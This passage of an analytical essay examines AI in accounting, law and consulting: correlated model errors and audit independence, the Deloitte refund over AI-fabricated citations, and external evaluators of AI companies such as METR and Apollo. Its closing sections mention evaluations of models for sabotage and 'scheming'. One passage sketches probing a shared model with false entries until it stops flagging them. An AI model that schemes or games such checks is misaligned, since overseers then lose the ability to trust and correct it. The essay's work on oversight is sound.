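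AI has played a visible part in some of the group's other deals. Grant Thornton's Polish firm, with more than 1,200 staff, agreed to join the American-led group in 2025, and its chief executive named access to AI technology as one of the benefits, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Grant Thornton Advisors Grows European Reach With Poland Firm* (2025). He also mentioned cross-border services, which partners had given GAO as a reason for the mergers of the 1980s. Such statements are weak evidence of motive, because firms that have decided to sell have an incentive to talk about technology in the press release.

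AI might discourage these investors, who buy accounting firms partly because clients reliably pay for many hours of staff time. CPA Trendlines' *Private Equity's Big Bet Faces an AI Shake-Up* points out that AI could weaken this source of profit, though it also suggests that scale may come to matter more. A roll-up depends on reselling the combined firm for more than its parts cost, and some resales have already failed. In February 2026 the sale of Xeinadin, one of the UK's 20 largest accounting firms, fell through, and Public Accountant (2026) reports that observers took this as a reason to doubt whether the trend would last.

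### The Big Four reduce their staff

Koltin thinks the Big Four are too large for private equity to absorb. None of them has merged with another or lost its place among the four, and the most visible changes have been in their staffing. In 2025 PwC planned to cut its hiring of American graduates by about a third over three years. KPMG reduced its number of American audit partners in 2026.

Cutting partners and cutting graduate hiring affect an audit firm's costs differently. A firm with 1,000 partners and 7,700 other professionals has 7.7 staff per partner. If it removes 100 partners and keeps everyone else, the ratio rises to about 8.6, and in Doogar and Easley's model the firm becomes cheaper and wins clients. If it hires fewer graduates instead, the ratio falls, and the firm becomes more expensive unless software does the graduates' work. A firm that does both may expect each remaining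 partner to supervise more AI and fewer juniors, which would affect how the next generation of partners learns the job.

But firms also cut graduate hiring when fewer staff leave, when they move work to cheaper offices abroad, or when they hired too many people in a boom. A firm can cut partners just to raise the profit of those who stay. AI could explain the cuts, but an ordinary slowdown would explain them nearly as well.

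Clients have started to ask for a share of the savings. KPMG successfully pressed Grant Thornton, which audits its international organisation, to lower its fee because AI had made the work cheaper. Few clients know as well as KPMG what an audit costs, so an ordinary company might not be able to negotiate a similar cut. In a Thomson Reuters survey that Britton describes, 78 percent of corporate clients said improvements in quality through AI were very important or essential, but only 6 percent said most of their providers were delivering them. About a third said they would reconsider some of their providers within a year.

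Companies that reconsider their auditor have usually ended up with another Big Four firm. Clients' impatience will probably lower fees a little and lead all four firms to adopt AI, without changing which firms make up the Big Four. Mid-sized companies have more firms to choose from, so they can threaten to leave more effectively.

### Law: higher prices at the top, more hours below

Law has always been much less concentrated than audit, partly because a law firm can't act for both sides in a dispute. If four firms did all the legal work for large companies, many companies would find that all four already represented an opponent. So AI should mainly change who gets which legal work.

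Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) examined this for the United States in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*. All three work for micro1, a company that produces tests of legal AI, but their main results rely on court records, government statistics and industry figures. They looked at three places the work could go.

First, people can do without a lawyer. In federal civil cases other than prisoners' petitions, the share with at least one side representing itself stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 percent for almost two decades, then rose from 11.6 percent in fiscal 2022 to 16.8 percent in fiscal 2025. Relative to petitions from prisoners, most of whom already represented themselves, in the same 89 court districts, the share rose by 6.6 percentage points, or by 5.7 points after allowing for an earlier trend. The rise was largest in cases that require a long written complaint,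 such as civil rights cases, and small in areas such as intellectual property.

The rise in people representing themselves is the study's best evidence that AI changed anything, but lawyers lost less business than that rise might suggest. The number of cases in which both sides had lawyers also grew, and household spending on legal services in 2025 was 12 percent above its earlier trend. Many of the people who represented themselves might otherwise have dropped their cases.

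Second, companies can hire their own lawyers. Keeping an in-house specialist costs a fixed amount each year, so it pays only above a certain amount of work:

hours needed = yearly fixed cost ÷ (outside price per hour − in-house cost per hour)

Suppose the fixed cost is $300,000, an outside firm charges $600 an hour and each in-house hour costs $200. The company needs 750 hours of this work a year to justify hiring its own specialist. If AI cuts the in-house cost to $100 an hour and the outside price to $400, the company needs 1,000 hours, so hiring becomes less attractive even though in-house work costs less than before.

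The share of privately employed lawyers who work outside law firms rose from 22.8 percent in 2010 to 28.7 percent in 2019, but only to 29.0 percent by 2024. Current AI tools may be too unreliable for companies to stop using outside lawyers. On a test by the legal AI company Harvey, the best system in October 2026 met every requirement on only about a quarter of the tasks. In a separate run of the same test, the best ordinary model met about 83 percent of the individual requirements.

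Third, companies can move work from expensive law firms to cheaper ones, and this is where the industry changed most. Revenue at the 100 largest American firms grew by 13 percent in 2025. In a sample of 50 of them, billable hours grew by 0.1 percent and rates rose by about 9 percent. Together, hours and rates explain growth of about 9.4 percent (1.001 × 1.093 = 1.094). The rest may come from fixed fees, foreign offices and differences between the two samples. Midsize firms billed about 5 percent more hours in the second half of 2025. The top group's standard rates were above $1,000 an hour, compared with roughly $600 at other firms.

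Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation for why the most expensive firms could raise prices as cheaper rivals improved. Some clients care a lot about price and some hardly at all. When a cheaper firm gets better, the first group leaves, and the expensive firm can charge the second group more. If the expensive firm does not use AI itself, the markup that earns it the most profit is

price − cost = 1 ÷ average price sensitivity

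where price sensitivity is the share of work lost for each extra dollar on the hourly rate. Suppose a $1 rise loses 1 percent of routine work and 0.2 percent of sensitive work, such as a hostile takeover. If the firm's hours are half routine, the average is 0.6 percent and the best markup is 1 ÷ 0.006, or $167 an hour. If routine work falls to a third of its hours, the average is about 0.47 percent and the markup rises to $214.

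Average rates can also rise when no client pays a higher rate. A firm that bills 60 hours at $1,200 and 40 at $800 averages $1,040 an hour. If it loses half of the cheaper hours, the average rises to $1,100. The published figures don't separate this effect from a real increase in price.

If the model is right, clients with routine work gain from AI, and clients with sensitive work pay for some of that gain. The largest firms would earn more while doing a smaller share of the work, so their share of revenue would be a misleading measure of how much of the market they control.

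Law firms that earn less per lawyer also seem to use AI more. Zhang and colleagues matched 41 large firms to a careers guide's ranking of how well each had integrated AI. Firms in the top tier for AI integration averaged $1.30 million per lawyer, and those in the bottom tier averaged $1.61 million. They suggest that firms competing for routine work have more reason to cut costs, and that clients with the most at stake may forbid their lawyers to use AI. The sample is small, the ranking depends on what junior lawyers said, and even the lower-earning firms are among the largest in the country. The result is still mild evidence against the idea that the richest firms will pull ahead because they can afford the most AI.

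AI may have had little to do with the shift of work between firms. Clients had been moving routine matters to cheaper firms long before 2022. In the deal boom of 2021, the largest firms' revenue, after inflation, was already 10 percent above its earlier trend, about the same as in 2025. Zhang and colleagues found that hours in patent and tax work, where AI scores relatively well, had started to decline before companies could use AI.

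Large law firms have also been merging. Allen & Overy of London merged with Shearman & Sterling of New York in 2024. Late in 2025, Ashurst and Perkins Coie announced plans to combine, as did Hogan Lovells and Cadwalader. Each deal joins firms that are strong in different places, as the big accounting mergers did. Even if all of them succeed, clients will still have dozens of large firms to choose from.

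Outside ownership has come to law more slowly than to accounting, since most American states still allow only lawyers to own law firms. England has allowed outside ownership for more than a decade. Arizona dropped its ban in 2021 and approved a law firm owned by KPMG in 2025. Elsewhere, investors use a version of the accounting split. They own a company that runs the law firm's offices, technology and marketing, while the lawyers own the practice. Koltin says private equity firms are testing this with personal injury practices. Barrios expects the pattern he found in accounting to appear in law. If it does, fees would probably rise first for routine local work, where clients seldom shop around.

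### Consulting

Consultants need no licence, and no law obliges a company to hire them. This should make consulting the easiest of the three professions for AI to disrupt, and its largest firms have had a difficult few years. McKinsey, for instance, shrank from about 45,000 staff in 2023 to about 40,000 in 2025. Consulting firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, when clients wanted help moving their business online, so much of the decline was probably the end of a boom. AI has made recovery harder, because a client can now get a competent market summary from a model in minutes.

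Some consultants now also tie part of their fee to a result, such as a fall in the client's costs, instead of charging for days worked. This suits a firm whose AI can do two weeks of a team's work in an afternoon. A firm that makes the same offer without good tools risks losing money.

Two former leaders of the British arms of EY and PwC launched Unity Advisory in 2025 with up to $300 million from the private equity firm Warburg Pincus. It sells tax, accounting and technology advice but does no audits, so it can advise companies that Big Four firms must turn away because they already audit them. It also has no old systems or large junior workforce to protect. Its founders still needed well-known names and a great deal of money, which suggests that AI has lowered the cost of entry but that entry is still hard. Private equity funded a new competitor in this case, but in accounting it has mostly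 reduced the number of competitors.

Consultants also compete with the companies whose AI models they pay to use. OpenAI and other model providers send their own engineers to build AI systems for large customers. Press reports in 2025 said OpenAI's fees for such projects started at about $10 million. A model provider knows its product better than any consultant, hears about new versions first and can afford to sell advice cheaply to win a customer for the model.

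If this continues, consulting could become concentrated among companies that were never consulting firms. This is unlikely to happen in audit soon, because a model provider can't sign an audit opinion unless it sets up a licensed firm that accountants control. The provider would then have to stay independent of every company the firm audited. Since large companies increasingly buy AI from the same few providers, the firm would have trouble finding clients it was allowed to take.

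### A merging middle and a secure top

The mergers of the past five years have mostly joined firms smaller than the market leaders. In audit, they have barely changed the Herfindahl index, a measure of market concentration, so competition authorities would have had little reason to stop most of them, even though local clients may already be paying more.

These mergers could help or harm large companies, depending on which clients the merged firms pursue. A stronger fifth firm would give multinationals their first real alternative to the Big Four since Andersen collapsed. But investors who want quick growth may find it easier to sell tax advice to mid-sized businesses than to spend years earning the trust of a bank's audit committee. In that case, the mergers would leave fewer potential rivals to the Big Four without adding competition for the largest audits.

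So far, AI has made it easier for new firms and model providers to sell advice, but it has done much less to help anyone who wants to audit a large company. The first sign of a change would be a very large company putting its audit out to tender and choosing a firm outside the Big Four, such as Grant Thornton.

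## Whether people can still check the work when everyone uses the same few models

A very large company that moved its audit from a Big Four firm to a challenger would normally get a fresh judgement of its accounts. That judgement would be less independent if both firms relied on the same AI model. If most professional firms depend on a few model providers, a company can get fewer independent opinions than there are firms, even if hundreds of firms stay in business.

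### Many firms, few model providers

Professional firms mostly build tools around models that they license from other companies. Deloitte Australia's in-house assistant, MyAssist, used two OpenAI models in 2025, according to a Deloitte letter that Australia's Department of Finance released. A government department that was Deloitte's client at the time had its own analysis tool, which ran on ChatGPT, also an OpenAI product.

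Small firms probably depend most on outside technology. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) reports that the six largest British audit firms generally prefer tools from their own global networks, and most would rather build a missing tool than buy one, while smaller firms are more likely to use vendors. Daniel Clark of ICAEW, an accountants' professional body, points out in its *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026) that most AI in audit comes as features added to existing products. A small firm may not even know which model those features use.

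A firm that builds its own tool usually licenses the model inside it, and the provider may not share its training data, as the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) notes. If that data included a mistaken reading of a new accounting standard, many firms could inherit the mistake, and none could find it by inspecting the data. But two firms with the same model will not always make the same errors, because each adds its own instructions, documents and audit methods.

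### How often two reviewers miss the same error

Correlated error is the tendency of several checkers to make the same mistake because they share a tool or method. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 percent of the errors in a set of accounts. If their misses are unrelated, the second reviewer misses 10 percent of what the first one missed, so 1 percent of errors get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, 10 percent get past both, because the second reviewer catches nothing the first one missed.

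Most cases fall somewhere between, and one formula covers them all:

both miss = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and *r* is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 when they are unrelated. When both miss rates are 10 percent, the first term is 0.01 and the two square roots multiply to 0.09. A correlation of 0.5 therefore gives 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5 percent.

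| First reviewer misses | Second reviewer misses | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 10% | 30% | 0 | 3% |

A second reviewer who misses 30 percent of errors, but different ones from the first reviewer, is more useful here than a careful reviewer whose missed errors correlate at 0.5 with the first reviewer's.

Correlated error would also make changing auditors less useful. A new auditor often finds mistakes that the old one missed. If three successive auditors each had an independent 10 percent chance of missing a long-running fraud, the fraud would survive all three one time in 1,000. If all three relied on the same tool and so missed the same frauds, the fraud would survive one time in ten. A dishonest finance director could license the same model and try out false entries until it stopped flagging them,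 although the auditor's own settings and documents would make this test less reliable.

### Why firms might share a model anyway

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing a better tool can leave everyone worse off, even if the tool never breaks down. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human assessor or with an algorithm that is more accurate than either assessor. The firms then hire in random order.

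If two firms hiring from the same candidates both use the algorithm, they get the same ranked list, and the firm that picks second has to take the second name. If that firm had its own assessor, it would choose based on a fresh look at the candidates. Under two fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of algorithm accuracy at which each firm does better using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

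Audit firms don't compete for the same candidate in this way, so the result does not carry over directly. The loss may also be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk, though it leaves open whether this holds in other models of monoculture. The lesson about incentives is more relevant to audit. Each firm has good reason to license the most accurate model it can get, and no firm earns anything for making different errors from its rivals, even though investors would benefit.

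### How similar the models' errors are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices among them would have matched 33 percent of the time. On a second set of questions, which 349 models answered, wrong answers matched 42 percent of the time, against 13 percent for random choices. Matching wrong answers are more dangerous than differing ones, because a disagreement would alert a reviewer to a problem.

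Models from the same company shared more errors, and more accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies. As models improve they make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes may overlap more.

The overlap seems to be at least as large on legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one. A few of the hardest questions were unfair because they depended on a document the models did not have.

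Another way to measure overlap is to ask how many independent opinions a group of models is worth. If *k* models have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, the answer is

effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge whether one sentence followed from another. On the main test, the average correlation between models was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. They all gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 questions, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them (9.1 percent). Nine independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same question. Ten human answers were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes across three tests, so people also share errors, but much less than the models do.

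If large audit firms' errors correlated as strongly as these models' errors, eight firms would be equivalent to 2.1 independent opinions and four would be equivalent to 1.8. The fall from eight large firms to four would then have removed little independence, because the correlated errors would already have removed most of it. This is only an analogy, since audit firms don't vote on the same accounts, but it shows that adding a fifth large firm would help less if it used the same model as the others.

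Using models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Kohli's three most similar pairs each combined models from different developers. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied pairs drawn from 15 open models that judged the same claims. With one method of reading the models' judgements, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method, that share rose slightly. In some pairs both models accepted 0.5 percent of the false claims, and in others 29 percent, so the choice of pair matters a great deal, but choosing by developer is a poor way to find pairs that share few errors.

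A second model helps more when it makes different mistakes from the first. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested six arrangements in which a second stage replaced one model's verdicts. The score rose by 10 points where the errors overlapped least and by 3 points where they overlapped most. The useful difference was that one model was reluctant to commit itself and the other was decisive, but six arrangements are too few to establish a rule.

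Testing models in pairs can also underestimate how often all of them fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems (5.2 percent), more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs. In auditing, the equivalent would be an error that every firm's tool missed, so a company could not catch it by changing auditors.

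Much of an audit involves judging forecasts, such as whether customers will pay or the company will survive the year. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

None of these tests used real audit files, and many of the models are now old. Audit firms also give their tools access to accounting standards and client documents, which should prevent some of the errors that come from a model's training. The results are good evidence that different models share many errors, but they don't show how often two audit firms' tools would miss the same fraud.

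### The Deloitte refund

A human reviewer inside the firm is supposed to catch the model's mistakes. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte for about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive, to do an independent assurance review of the system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte's final report, dated July 2025, cited nonexistent academic papers and included an invented quotation from a court judgment, as Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune.

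A welfare academic noticed the errors and contacted a journalist, whose enquiry appears in emails on the department's (DEWR's) website. Deloitte said in September that its staff had used MyAssist and ChatGPT near the end of the job to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. The firm wrote that staff had reviewed MyAssist's output and corrected some errors but missed others.

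In October Deloitte's Australian chief executive apologised to the department and gave a different explanation, saying the firm had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes (Deloitte, 2025). Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, about 22 percent of the contract's original value. The department maintained that the substance of the review still stood.

If staff skipped the review, the firm can fix the problem by enforcing its rules. If trained staff reviewed the text and failed to notice that some of the books in it did not exist, review is weaker than firms assume. It takes a minute to look up a book, so these were among the easiest AI errors to catch.

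The person who caught the errors worked outside the firm and knew the subject. Such people can read a published report, but audit files are confidential, and inspectors read only a sample of them. A similar error in an audit might come to light only if the company failed.

### Over-reliance and workload

People tend to accept a machine's output because a machine produced it, a habit called automation bias. Manrique and colleagues note that lawyers and judges in several countries have put AI-generated text into briefs and decisions without checking it, including citations to laws and cases that do not exist. In their own tests, models whose written answers kept most closely to the question tended to be less correct, which suggests that a reviewer who trusts an answer because it sounds relevant will often trust a wrong one. The legal examples show that over-reliance happens, but not how often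 it happens in professional firms.

AI may also leave reviewers with less time for each document. A manager with 40 hours to review 160 documents can spend 15 minutes on each. If AI lets the same team produce 480, the manager has five minutes for each. Firms that cut partners, as KPMG did in the United States, will also have fewer people to sign for the work. But AI can sort the documents by risk, so the manager can spend an hour on the riskiest and seconds on the routine ones.

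It is hard to find out how much AI output each partner signs for, partly because the firms have measured little. In 2024 the FRC asked the six largest British audit firms how they approve and monitor automated tools. The firms generally monitored only the most widely used tools, mostly to count how many teams used them, often for licensing. None formally measured whether the tools made audits better or worse, though the FRC understood that firms wanted to do more.

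All six tested their tools before release, for example by comparing a tool's output with the expected result. But only two listed a tool's limitations on its approval form. The others said they would cover limitations in training and guidance.

The headline of Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* (2025) is harsher than the FRC's findings. The FRC reviewed all automated tools, many of which contained no AI, and the firms were then using generative AI only for assistants such as chatbots. In March 2026 the FRC published guidance on newer AI tools, which its *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes as the first from any audit regulator. The guidance suggests that firms monitor how a tool affects audit quality but does not require it.

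A firm that tests only the tool cannot tell whether its reviewers catch errors the tool misses. Suppose the tool misses 5 percent of errors and a reviewer working separately misses 20 percent. If their misses are unrelated, 1 percent of errors get past both. If the reviewer accepts whatever the tool accepts, 5 percent do. The firm's test would show a 5 percent miss rate in both cases.

### How reviewers learned to review

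Junior staff have traditionally learned to spot wrong figures by working through thousands of correct ones. James O'Dowd, the founder of Patrick Morgan, argues in Bloomberg Government's *AI Quietly Rewrites Professional Services Firms' Talent Model* (2026) that AI now does the research, first drafts and reconciliations that built this judgement, and that training courses alone can't replace this work. His article is an opinion piece without data, but PwC's plan to hire a third fewer American graduates is consistent with his concern.

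Juniors may also get less practice because of offshoring. Audit firms have moved work to cheaper offices abroad for more than a decade, and about a quarter of the staff in KPMG's British audit practice are now offshore, according to *Big Four's offshore audit model draws scrutiny from UK regulator* (Umesh, 2026). The regulator is concerned that these teams now do work that requires professional judgement as well as routine testing. A firm may still have good reviewers, but they may be in India while the partner who signs the opinion is in London.

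Any loss of skill will take years to appear. The partners who sign audit opinions today trained before these tools existed, and a graduate hired in 2026 will probably not become a partner until the late 2030s. Inspection results could therefore stay good for a decade while the supply of capable reviewers shrinks. The FRC's guidance mentions the erosion of human expertise as a risk, but sets it aside to focus on the quality of individual audits.

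The old training may have been less valuable than its defenders remember. Juniors who spent months matching invoices to payments learned patience, but perhaps not much about judging whether a bank has set aside enough for bad loans. Juniors who investigate the strange entries that an AI tool finds could learn faster than those who mostly saw ordinary ones, if firms give them time to work out an answer before they see the model's.

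### What AI can check that people can't

AI can test every transaction, whereas auditors have usually tested a sample. KPMG uses AI to scan millions of accounting entries for anomalies. Suppose a company has 2 million entries, of which 200 are wrong. A random sample of 100 has about a 1 percent chance of including a wrong entry. A tool that catches 90 percent of errors would find 180 of the 200.

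The tool also produces false alarms. If it wrongly flags one correct entry in 1,000, it will add about 2,000 false alarms to the 180 real errors. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take about 360 hours, and a team that finds 11 false alarms for every real error may start to dismiss alarms too quickly. Auditors also choose samples more carefully than at random, looking for large and unusual items. The FRC adds that testing every entry may give weaker evidence about each one than traditional work on a sample does.

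A shared tool can still catch more errors than separate people checking the same work. If two people each miss 30 percent of errors independently, 9 percent get past both. If two firms use the same tool and it misses 5 percent, only 5 percent get past both, although the second firm adds nothing. The audit offices that hired AI specialists in the 2010s also gave somewhat more accurate opinions, though their tools were much simpler. Shared AI could therefore reduce the number of missed errors while making the remaining ones harder for anyone to find.

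At current token prices, a firm could repeat a large amount of analysis with a second model for less than the cost of a day of a partner's time. The FRC's guidance recommends using one model to review another where appropriate, because models may have different abilities and biases. Given the evidence on shared errors, a firm should choose the second model by testing which mistakes it makes, not just by picking another provider.

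Gorbett and colleagues describe a test that works even when nobody knows the right answer. A firm can ask a model to judge two opposite statements separately, such as "this lease runs for more than five years" and "this lease runs for five years or less". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. In their tests, after they corrected for models' tendency to answer yes, these contradictions exposed between 30 and 78 percent of the errors that two models shared. The test can't catch a model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent.

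### What an auditor must be able to do alone

ACCA's *AI related risks in audit* explains that under UK standards, the audit firm and the partner in charge remain fully responsible for the audit whatever tools they use. That gives shareholders someone to sue, but a signature is a check on the model's work only if the person signing could have reached a different conclusion.

The auditor needs to be able to say where the accounts are most likely to be wrong before seeing the tool's list. The FRC's guidance suggests something similar, with the reviewer identifying risks independently and comparing them with the tool's. The order matters because a reviewer who reads the tool's list first will tend to judge the items on it and not notice what is missing.

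The auditor also has to get evidence that came from neither the client nor the model, by asking a bank directly about a balance or visiting a warehouse to count the stock. A model that reads only the company's records can match forged invoices to forged payments without detecting the fraud. For the largest judgements, such as the value of a failing subsidiary, the auditor should be able to explain from the original documents why the figure is reasonable, without relying on the tool's explanation. If the tool finds no problems but the accounts still make no sense, the auditor has to be able to stop the audit and refuse to sign.

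Repeating all the work would remove most of the savings. In the FRC's example of a tool that summarises board minutes, the auditor still reads the minutes, and the tool helps mainly by pointing out what deserves attention. For larger jobs, the auditor could redo a random sample. An auditor who checks 60 of the tool's conclusions from scratch and finds them all correct can be about 95 percent confident that the tool is wrong less than 5 percent of the time. Such a sample would reveal a tool that often fails but would probably miss a rare fraud, so the auditor still needs the judgement to know where else to look.

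## Who checks the AI companies

An auditor can wreck a company's share price by refusing to sign its accounts, but no outsider has that kind of power over the companies that develop AI models. A small group of evaluators tests their models and reviews their safety claims, mostly on terms the companies have agreed to.

### The evaluators

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, studies how much AI models can do without human help and whether people could lose control of them. It split off from the Alignment Research Center in 2023. METR's website lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners. Apollo Research, founded in London, looks for deception in AI models. According to its *Scheming research*, in July 2026 it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for sabotage and "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues a goal its developers did not intend.

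Some evaluators specialise in a single danger. SecureBio tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, and Pattern Labs, since renamed Irregular, tests their hacking skills. In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes as outside testers of its o3 model. These testers received early versions of the model as well as the launch candidates.

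The government institutes are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They don't need the developers' money, and they can use classified knowledge about weapons. But their governments set them up without legal power to make a developer hand over a model. They also rely partly on the private evaluators, since METR works with the British institute and gives technical help to the European Commission's AI Office.

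Accountants have examined how companies manage AI much more than what the models can do. In January 2025 Schellman, an American compliance auditor, certified Anthropic against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Such a certificate confirms that a company has procedures for assessing risks, but a company with good procedures can still have a dangerous model. PwC launched its Assurance for AI service in 2025, but none of the Big Four was among the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in autumn 2026.

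Accenture was the first very large professional firm to join them. It began as the consulting arm of Arthur Andersen and split from it shortly before the Enron scandal. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced in September that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test Anthropic's models and their safeguards from inside Anthropic. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work.

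### How an outside evaluation works

An AI company usually chooses its own evaluator. It can pick any organisation, and it can decide each time whether to have an evaluation at all. A listed company also chooses its auditor, but only from firms registered with a regulator and required to follow the regulator's standards.

Organizations that check AI companies are funded in more varied ways than auditors. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. AI companies also give it access to models and free tokens, which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Taxpayers fund the government institutes. Accenture is a commercial firm. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation.

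An evaluator with access only to the released product can't see what the company tested and decided before launch. Early access to a model lets an evaluator find problems in time for the company to fix them before launch. OpenAI has given outsiders such access since GPT-4, and it describes this work as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods. An evaluator who can also read internal records and talk to staff can check what the company says about itself, including about models it never releases.

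The terms of four recent arrangements show how much they differ:

| Arrangement | What the evaluators could see | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March 2026 | Each company's most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning | Companies approved what METR disclosed and could withdraw without any public notice |
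| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Test scores of unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with staff | Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, but METR could say that it had done so |
| METR staff inside Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | No veto, and redactions only in categories agreed beforehand |
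| Four assessors at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Whatever falls within a scope agreed with each assessor | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

The first row comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies' right to withdraw silently is a serious weakness, because an auditor's refusal to sign matters only if investors hear about it. If one of the four companies had left after a bad result, readers would have seen a report on the other three and had no reason to worry about the fourth.

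Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes much better terms. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. Anthropic can require redactions of information such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

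OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) lists Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's four assessors. Transluce is a non-profit that builds tools for understanding AI systems. Goodfire is a start-up that studies the inner workings of models, and OpenAI's rival Anthropic invested in it in 2025. Audit rules mainly guard against examiners who have reason to please their clients. An assessor with a rival among its shareholders might have the opposite bias, and OpenAI would also have to trust it with secrets the rival would like to know.

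Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. But those examiners are government employees who can demand documents and order a bank to change its practices, and the bank can't tell them to leave. In the newsletter article *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges objects that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has over it. A team of six is also small for a company of Anthropic's size.

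Gyges also thinks METR's staff would fail an accountant's independence test. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Audit regulators take such ties seriously. In 2016 EY paid the SEC $9.3 million over two cases in which audit staff had become too close to clients, one involving a romantic relationship between an EY partner and a client's chief accounting officer. But a strict rule would exclude most of the few people who can do METR's kind of work, because they have worked with, studied with or befriended someone at an AI company.

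Evaluators also have to protect what they learn. Attackers stole a key to some of METR's accounts for public models in March 2026, and in May they tried to reach internal data through a system METR had left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they accessed nothing sensitive, but it called the incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

### What METR could tell the public about Anthropic

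Anthropic's August 2026 risk report partly covered the danger that AI could speed up its own development faster than people can manage. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that the private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two and added that the company might plausibly have exceeded it. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

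METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. An outsider could not have found that out from public information.

METR then made its own estimate for October. Most of its team thought Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They attributed roughly 80 percent of the increase to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, but it worked from records and interviews and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

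According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the redactions made the work harder to check. This is a better reason than ordinary commercial secrecy, since a report meant to reduce the danger of rapid AI progress would do harm if it helped competitors speed up. But it could also justify withholding almost any inconvenient detail about how a model was trained.

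Financial auditors also publish a verdict without the evidence behind it, but investors have reason to trust it because auditors follow published standards, are inspected and can be sued. None of these safeguards supports METR's verdict, so its readers have to rely on METR's reputation and on its willingness to say which conclusions depend on hidden evidence.

METR (2026) publicly disagreed with Anthropic in May, when it published a review finding that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR published an updated review covering them. This is a modest success for an organization that can't order companies to act. But METR needed Anthropic's consent to publish the criticism, and a company in more trouble might refuse.

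### The dismissals at OpenAI

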